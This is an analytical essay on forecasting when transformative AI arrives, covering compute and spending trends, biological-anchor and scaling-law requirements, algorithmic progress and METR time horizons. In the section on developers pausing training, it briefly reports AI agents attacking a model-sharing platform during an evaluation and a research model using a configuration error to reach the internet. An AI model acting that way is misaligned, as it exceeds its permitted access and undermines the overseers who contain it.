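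OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% after five. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 80% in three years. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that companies were already competing for a tight supply.

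### Paying for it

After that, the leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as chip production, and faster production costs more. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The large cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI expected the industry's total to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product.

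Each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year, so for chip production to keep growing fourfold a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of about 3.1 a year (4 / 1.3). Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would then reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of today's gross world product. Epoch concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

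Even the current pace is straining company finances. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors, who could decide to stop funding them.

The stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. In the example with 137 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, flat spending on steadily better chips would still multiply the stock by 1.8 in 2028 and by 1.6 in 2029. A forecaster who expects spending to level off should therefore predict slower growth in the stock, not zero growth.

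### Lead times

Companies also have to wait longer for each larger batch of compute. Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argue that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between the decision to invest and the release of the resulting model. Investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold increase at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They will pay for one step, wait for the returns and then decide on the next, so longer waits slow the growth of compute.

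| Main constraint | A developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

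When Edelman and Ho wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. A simple extrapolation reaches $1 trillion around 2030, and their adjustment for lead times delays that to about 2035. The five-year delay depends on letting lead times accumulate from step to step. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the date by less than two years.

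Their own account also leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Their best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but they later compare a possible four months with eight. They also mention that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years.

Spending has shown no slowdown since then. OpenAI's compute budget tripled in 2026, faster than the 2.2 times a year that Edelman and Ho extrapolated. They expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but a newer Epoch AI table shows it reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Both are weak evidence against their argument, which is about larger investments still to come. Edelman and Ho also expected that developers could grow training compute fivefold for another year or two by shifting chips from other work, so a slowdown in training runs wasn't due before about 2027.

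### Power, chips, data and latency to 2030

The most detailed case that growth can continue is a 2024 study by Epoch AI, which concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The study assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one company could obtain 10 to 40% of the relevant supply of chips or distributed power.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic would halve it, and training three times as long would cut it by another factor of three, for a combined factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. It would last about seven months instead of Llama's 72 days, which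 is still within the economic limit.

The last column below shows when fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would reach the top of each range.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Trend reaches the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Mid-2029 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Late summer 2030 |
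| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Spring 2031 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Mid-2033 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Early 2033 |

Latency is the delay that arises in training because a model has to finish processing one batch of data before it starts the next. Larger batches help only up to a point, after which extra chips no longer shorten the run.

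This study tested growth of about 4 times a year, although people often cite it as support for the compute trend. If compute grows 5 times a year, the largest training run will pass 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029. Reaching that size from Grok 4 takes growth of 3.8 times a year if the deadline is the start of 2030, and 3.0 times a year if it is the end of 2030. Fivefold annual growth could continue through 2030, but only if the supply of power and chips is near the top of the study's ranges. The study also left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

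Power capacity has so far grown faster than the study's central estimates imply. The study projected about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres in the United States by 2030. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. If OpenAI meets that forecast, it alone will have about a third of the capacity projected for the whole country in 2030.

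Chip supply is also on track. Even if sales grow only 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about 870 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, and one company with 12% of them could supply the 100 million that the study describes as likely for a single training run. But this requires sales growth to last four more years, and if capital spending keeps growing 70% a year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $4.9 trillion in 2029.

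Data on individual sites allow a check over a shorter period. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. xAI's Colossus 2 was due to set the record in July 2026 with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Each H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation a run that filled the site for 8.6 months would reach

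$$1.1 \times 10^6 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2.26 \times 10^7\ \text{s} \approx 10^{28}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A training run on Colossus 2 that started in July 2026 would finish in spring 2027, about when fivefold growth from Grok 4 reaches the size of that run. A single site therefore has enough hardware to stay on the trend until then, though xAI shares Colossus 2 with other users and would have to give all of it to the run.

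After that, the planned sites fall behind the trend. No site in the table breaks Colossus 2's record until October 2027. Hyperion's 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 would allow about 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September of that year, when the trend would reach nearly 9 × 10²⁸. Developers could close the gap by training across several sites or by using 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. They may also have plans that Epoch hasn't found.

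### When developers choose to wait

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back training that they apparently had the chips to run. OpenAI announced its first slowdown in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI said it was slowing down because its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, and because early evidence suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety work.

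During the slowdown, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for Yicai. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 19 August.

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

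Anthropic then postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted stronger safeguards first and would extend the delay if progress by January didn't satisfy him. Smaller research runs continued. As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released two new models in November, but that employees of both companies told Axios that stopping the training of more advanced models was among the options under discussion.

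The table shows how much training compute would grow during each delay at the fivefold rate.

| Delay | Length | Growth missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | 6% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 5% |
| Anthropic, from November | At least 6 weeks | At least 20% |
| Hypothetical halt | 1 year | 400% |

OpenAI's new safeguards also use compute. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the model activity it monitors. If that applied to a whole training run, it would put the run about six weeks behind the compute trend. This would be a one-time delay and wouldn't change the trend's growth rate.

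No one could find delays this small in a compute series. Even Epoch's best-documented estimates may be off by a factor of three, and ordinary growth varies by about a factor of two from year to year. A delayed run may also return to the trend line, because the developer can use chips that arrived during the delay. If one company stops for longer, another may set the record instead. Outsiders can't always tell a safety pause from a training run that went badly, as some readers of OpenAI's August announcement pointed out.

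A shared limit could have a much larger effect. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a ceiling for capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts text after pre-training (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). Under a ceiling on that measure, better algorithms would let developers reach the limit with less compute, so the largest pre-training runs might shrink. Developers might also move the saved compute to post-training, which can make a model more capable without changing that measure.

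A curve fitted to past training runs does not show whether developers will agree to such a limit. Its slope reflects years in which companies nearly always chose to train larger models when they could, and its error range reflects how much their timing varied. A forecaster has to add the chance of a halt separately. For example, someone who expects the 10³⁰ FLOP run in spring 2030 but sees a one-in-four chance of a two-year halt before then should put a quarter of the probability around spring 2032. The length and probability of the halt are judgements about companies and governments, and more compute data would not make them more accurate.

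## Converting compute into a date

To name a year, a forecaster with a starting point and a growth rate still needs a compute requirement. If *R* is the requirement, *C*<sub>0</sub> is the training compute of today's largest model and *g* is growth in orders of magnitude a year, then

$$\text{years to go} = \frac{\log_{10} R - \log_{10} C_0}{g}$$

The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025.

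| Requirement | Growth of 5 times a year (*g* = 0.70) | Growth of 2.5 times a year (*g* = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 4.7 years, about 2030 | 8.3 years, about 2034 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 13.3 years, about 2039 | 23.4 years, about 2049 |

Raising the requirement from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ FLOP delays the date by about 9 years at the faster growth rate and 15 at the slower one. Switching from the faster rate to the slower one delays the date by about 4 years for 10³⁰ FLOP and 10 years for 10³⁶ FLOP, because the whole distance to the requirement is divided by the growth rate *g*.

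The date therefore depends most on the requirement, *R*, and past training runs don't show what *R* is, because nobody has trained the AI it describes. A range of six orders of magnitude for *R* is modest compared with the ranges in published forecasts.

### Requirements based on the brain

The oldest way to choose a compute requirement is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared computers with the brain's operations per second. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

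In her 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train, not just run, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* summarises her six "anchors", each of which gives a range for the compute a developer would need using 2020 algorithms.

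| Anchor | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation that a person's brain performs during childhood |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that learns from cheap data points |
| Medium-horizon network | The same network with more expensive data points |
| Long-horizon network | The same network with very expensive data points |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome suggests, and very expensive data points |
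| Evolution | Computation that evolution performed between the first animals with neurons and humans |

The three network anchors start from the brain's computation and adjust it for the inefficiency of artificial networks. This gives a parameter count, and experiments on existing networks suggest how many data points a network of that size needs. The "effective horizon" is how long the model must work to get one useful data point. In language modelling, a data point is a single prediction, but a model learning to plan may have to act for hours before its plan succeeds or fails. The training compute required rises in proportion to the horizon, so lengthening the horizon from one second to one day multiplies the requirement by 86,400. If the compute available for training grows fivefold a year, this makes the forecast date seven years later.

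Cotra's median was about 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor, 10³¹ for the short-horizon network and 3 × 10³³ for the genome. She gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. She trimmed the bottom of the range because developers had already trained models with that much compute and none was transformative. The resulting distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

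To turn this into dates, she made the same calculation for each future year:

1. Forecast the price of compute, which she expected to halve every 2.5 years for 50 years.
2. Forecast how much a company or government would spend on one training run.
3. Divide spending by price to get the largest affordable run.
4. Lower the requirement to allow for better algorithms. For the short-horizon and genome anchors, she halved it every three years, up to a total saving of two or three orders of magnitude.
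5. Find the share of the requirement distribution that the largest affordable run covers. This share is the probability that transformative AI is affordable by then.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### A wide distribution from single numbers

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that these percentages leave out much of the uncertainty. Cotra used a distribution for the compute requirement but a single forecast each for prices, algorithms and spending. Suppose the requirement is 12 orders of magnitude away. If compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is 30 years. If growth could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, the wait could be anywhere from 20 to 40 years, but a model that uses only the 0.4 rate gives 30 years with no range.

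Cotra tested other inputs, and her aggressive and conservative versions gave medians of 2040 and 2090. She also said that she had spent most of her time on the compute requirement and held the other forecasts only tentatively, but the headline percentages don't include that uncertainty.

The critique also called her price forecast too optimistic, since prices had recently halved only every 3.5 years, and concluded that the date should be later and less certain. A reader replied that more uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely, and that chips designed for AI might improve faster than computing in general. The reader has been right about chips so far, since Epoch AI's two estimates, that performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 or 1.49 a year, correspond to prices halving every 2.3 or 1.7 years.

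Some defenders, such as Holden Karnofsky in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, value the model as a way to limit the plausible range of dates rather than pinpoint one. Karnofsky had argued that even very high compute requirements would probably become affordable this century. According to the critique, however, this bound rests mainly on the price forecast, and under Cotra's own conservative inputs, compute doesn't come close to the evolution anchor by 2100.

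### How Cotra's inputs turned out

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

Her forecasts of prices and spending were close, according to the retrospective, but she left out the growth in the length of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI estimates that they improve threefold a year. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 4 and 243.

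Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She reduced this rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a goal that nobody can yet measure. On a log scale, her reduction accounts for about a third of the gap between her figure and Epoch's, and the choice of source accounts for the rest. The retrospective suggests that AlexNet's performance was an easy target by 2019, which left less room for improvement than at the frontier.

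Her limits on algorithmic progress also look too strict. She allowed the short-horizon network two orders of magnitude of improvement, which developers would have used up in just over four years at a threefold gain per year.

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) shows how much such errors matter. Crox reran a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. In Davidson's version, effective compute grew about 2.5 times a year, and Crox used Epoch's data to raise that to about 12. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the expected growth as 3.6 times a year, but 3.6 is its own figure for the actual growth of physical compute.) Crox also lowered the requirement. The table shows when the model predicts that AI could automate the whole economy.

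| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows 2.5 times a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| Effective compute grows 12 times a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

According to Astral Codex Ten, correcting the algorithm estimate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. Crox's results don't support the same conclusion for Davidson's model. Correcting the growth of both compute and algorithms moves that model's forecast only to late 2034, and the rest of the change comes from the lower requirement.

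Crox derived that requirement from two judgements. He estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. He says the first number is hard to ground in data and that using 0.25% or 15% instead would change the result substantially.

Because transformative AI hasn't arrived, Astral Codex Ten scores Cotra's date of 2052 against other forecasts, which now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If those forecasts are too early, her date could still prove more accurate. The errors in her inputs are more certain because they can be checked against later data.

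### Do the errors in the anchors cancel?

Nothing since 2020 has directly tested the requirement. The 2022 forecasting tournament had no question about it either, although *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* calls it a very important driver of the results.

Astral Codex Ten defends Cotra's requirement by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out. It considers a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days the most plausible anchor. This anchor falls near the average, so using it alone barely changes the forecast. The retrospective adds that current AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, which would rule out the shortest horizon.

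That last step mixes up two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's horizon is a measure of how much compute it takes to produce a data point for training, while a task's length is how long a person needs to do it. Language models learned largely by predicting one token at a time, which is the short-horizon case, and they now complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon training can produce more capability than Cotra's longer-horizon estimates imply.

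*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, rejects the averaging. Rough guesses can produce a good total if each is only slightly wrong. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, the combined error is typically less than a factor of five. But averaging doesn't help if the guesses come from an unsound method. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, where nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. It argues that the computation in individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that keeping the number should make readers doubt the other anchors too.

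The two also disagree about whether AI has changed in a way the forecasting model couldn't handle. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a new approach to AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten says that no such change has happened. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that reasoning models' use of extra compute while they answer is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. A commenter on the reply objects that compute used this way soon costs more than hiring people. Either way, a requirement stated only in training compute doesn't count the compute a model uses after training.

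### Requirements based on scaling laws

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a method that avoids comparisons with the brain. It assumes that if nobody can tell an AI's work from a person's, the AI is as good at that work. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method through a game in which a judge reads a scientific text and guesses whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs to be 90% sure.

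Scaling laws predict how much text that is. A model's loss *L* can't fall below a floor *L*<sub>min</sub>, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The excess above the floor is the average evidence per token that separates the model's writing from a person's. A judge who begins with even odds and reasons perfectly is 90% sure when the odds reach 9 to 1, so

$$\text{tokens needed} \approx \frac{\ln 9}{L - L_{\min}} \approx \frac{2.2}{L - L_{\min}}$$

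Real judges use evidence less well, so Epoch multiplies the result by a "human slowdown factor", with an 80% range of 6.6 to 433. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is 50 and the model must fool a person for a paper of 10,000 tokens. A perfect judge then has to need 200 tokens, which makes the excess loss 2.2 / 200 = 0.011. The Chinchilla scaling law gives the excess for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

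$$L - L_{\min} = \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

The combination that needs the least compute for an excess of 0.011 has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 2 × 10¹⁷ tokens. Six times their product is about 3 × 10³² FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level and algorithms don't improve, it will reach this amount in late 2033.

Epoch's model uses probability distributions instead of single values and adds forecasts for algorithms, prices and spending. It also rules out amounts of compute that developers have already used without producing transformative AI. Its median date for transformative AI was 2033, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 79% by 2100. Epoch describes its compute requirement as an upper bound, because AI could transform science without imitating scientists perfectly.

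The resulting date depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Convergence Analysis changed the settings in Epoch's interactive model and recorded the median date.

| Setting | Median date |
|---|---|
| Epoch's own estimates | 2033 |
| Human slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Model must fool the judge for ten times as much text | 2057 |
| Human slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |

The longer text matters so much because excess loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the Chinchilla fit, cutting excess loss to a tenth takes about three million times as much compute.

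The fit is also uncertain. Epoch's 2024 attempt to replicate it gave different constants, which lower the worked example's requirement from 3 × 10³² to about 10³⁰ FLOP and move the date from late 2033 to spring 2030. Convergence Analysis found a similar effect in a separate version of Epoch's code, where the new constants lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044. Even before this change, that version differed from the interactive model by two decades, apparently because it used different values for the judge and the text.

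The Direct Approach also extends the scaling law far beyond its data. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the example relies on the law holding for almost nine more orders of magnitude. The example needs about ten times as much data as the top of Epoch's estimated range for 2030, though the new constants would bring the requirement within that range. The law describes internet text and may not hold for scientific writing.

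Even if the scaling law holds, a model could write a convincing paper without doing good research. The judge sees only the text, so the paper could describe a plausible experiment that nobody ran. Epoch presents the Direct Approach as a theoretical framework and advises against relying on its exact dates. The approach replaces the analogy with the brain with measurements of AI models, but those measurements describe how well a model predicts text. It still assumes that a model that predicts text well enough could automate science.

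### Counting better algorithms

If a requirement assumes today's algorithms, the formula has to use the growth of effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. The table shows how much this matters. It again starts from Grok 4, and both requirements assume mid-2025 algorithms.

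| Algorithms improve each year by | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Spring 2030 | Late 2038 |
| 1.3 times | Summer 2029 | Early 2037 |
| 3 times | Spring 2028 | Mid-2033 |
| 6 times | Autumn 2027 | Late 2031 |
| 20 times | Early 2027 | Early 2030 |

The compute requirement and the starting point must assume algorithms from the same year. Crox's requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP assumes 2022 algorithms. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a developer with 2025 algorithms would need 27 times less, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Comparing the 2022 figure with Grok 4's physical compute would ignore those three years of progress.

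Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more than the figures in the table. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use METR's time horizons to estimate progress of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about 6× a year from its combined capability score, with a range of 1× to 50×. Its central estimate rises to 9× when it tracks the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

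Part of the disagreement comes from the task, as with AlexNet. Part of it comes from the calculation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that a model's score equals *k* times the natural logarithm of its training compute, plus a term *b* for the quality of its algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta b / k}$$

With the central values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, progress is a factor of 5.9 a year, or about 6. But *k* is in the exponent, so small differences in it change the result a lot. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The second family gives a *k* of 0.20 and progress by a factor of about 4 a year, while the third gives 0.12 and a factor of about 20. The paper treats the third result as suspect but reports no strong reason to exclude it.

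### Why a trend over time can't separate the causes

Researchers need model families because the history of the frontier can't show how much progress came from algorithms. Suppose the capability score is *y* = *k*(ln *C* + ln *A*), where *C* is training compute and *A* is the quality of algorithms. If both grow exponentially, at logarithmic rates *g*<sub>C</sub> and *g*<sub>A</sub>, the score rises each year by

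$$k\,(g_C + g_A)$$

A chart of scores over time shows only this product. The frontier score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rises by 0.55 a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, both columns below fit this rise equally well.

| | Slow algorithms | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 3 times | 20 times |
| *k* | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Yearly rise in score, as observed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
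| Yearly rise if training compute stops growing | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The two values of *k* match those measured for the second and third Llama families, so we can't tell from the measurements which column is more accurate.

A regression of scores on compute and release dates has the same problem. Compute grows and algorithms improve over time, so attributing more of the gain to one and less to the other barely changes the fit. More years of data don't help if both trends stay steady. To separate the two effects, researchers need models that differ in compute but share algorithms, such as the small and large members of a family. Even this comparison assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says there isn't enough data to test that assumption in detail.

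### What a compute slowdown would do to the date

The split between compute and algorithmic progress matters most if compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress would then slow too, because researchers need compute for experiments. If they are right, a forecast that assumes algorithms will keep improving at their old pace would give too early a date.

Their model predicts METR's time horizon, a measure that other forecasters also use instead of a comparison with the human brain. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

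Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon *Y* depends on effective training compute, so *Y* = *F*(*AC*) for some function *F*. They assume that algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here *E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* sets how much extra experiments help, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>. That rate settles down once the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

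$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*, the growth rate of the time horizon is

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A) = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

where *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. From this, Whitfill and colleagues infer that *ε* is constant, so horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If *g* halves, *g*<sub>Y</sub> halves as well.

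To check whether *ε* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. After they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within the groups. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues say the evidence isn't decisive.

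The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029 to 2030 rate. In this scenario, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the simple trend predicts.

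More distant milestones have longer delays because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown. METR's original trend doubles the horizon every seven months. If the growth rate halved, each doubling would take 14 months, so a milestone 12 doublings away would arrive seven years late. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, delays get longer still, and the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

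The same reasoning applies to the simpler date formula. Suppose growth in training compute slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, and the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2025 algorithms. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the requirement is met 10.6 years after Grok 4. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, algorithms improve only 1.9-fold a year and the wait is 13.9 years.

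The data behind the model include no long compute slowdown, so they can't show what effect one would have. The same two steady trends would also appear if another steadily growing input, such as the number of researchers, had driven part of the progress. The model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that they no longer depend on more hardware.

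Their appendix adds human researchers to the model, using an estimate that labour has about two-thirds of the weight in OpenAI's algorithmic research and experimental compute one-third. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so the conclusion barely changes.

But with that weight, the conclusion could still fail if research labour grew fast enough. Suppose research compute had been growing as fast as time horizons, about 3.3 times a year, and its growth then halved. On the appendix's numbers, research labour would have to grow about 5.5 times a year to keep time horizons on trend. No company can hire at that rate for long, but AI systems that do research could supply the extra labour. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast therefore applies only until AI can replace a large share of researchers.

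In their scenario, growth slows only from about 2028, so Epoch AI's November 2026 figures don't yet test it. Epoch reported that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

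## Testing published forecasts for borrowed authority

Anyone with the data can check how a forecaster arrived at a prediction for 2030, even though it is too early to score it. Five checks help separate the support that comes from AI data from the support that comes from elsewhere.

1. **Hindcast from several past dates.** Compare each hindcast with a naive rule such as "no growth". The method fails if the naive rule does about as well, or if the curve wins from only one lucky starting date.
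2. **Score rival curves on later data.** The forecast fails if a curve with a very different future predicts the new data just as well.
3. **Simulate data from the fitted model.** The model fails if the real data contain patterns that almost never appear in the simulations, which is how Clauset and colleagues ruled out several power laws.
4. **Change the inputs.** If the starting point gets a thousand times worse and the date barely moves, the date comes from the shape of the curve and not from the data.
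5. **Remove the analogy with other technologies.** Cross out Moore's law and everything like it. The forecast fails if the only support left is a close fit to past data.

Two forecasts of AI capability make good test cases because their workings are public and both have drawn detailed criticism. They go one step beyond extrapolating compute, by extending a trend in what AI models can do.

### METR's time-horizon trend

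Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person about a second, and the longest take 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

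Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability *p* of completing a task that takes a person time *t*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

*β* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes.

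A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The table shows doubling times on both suites, with data up to late 2025.

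| Models released since | Original suite | New suite | Yearly growth on the new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

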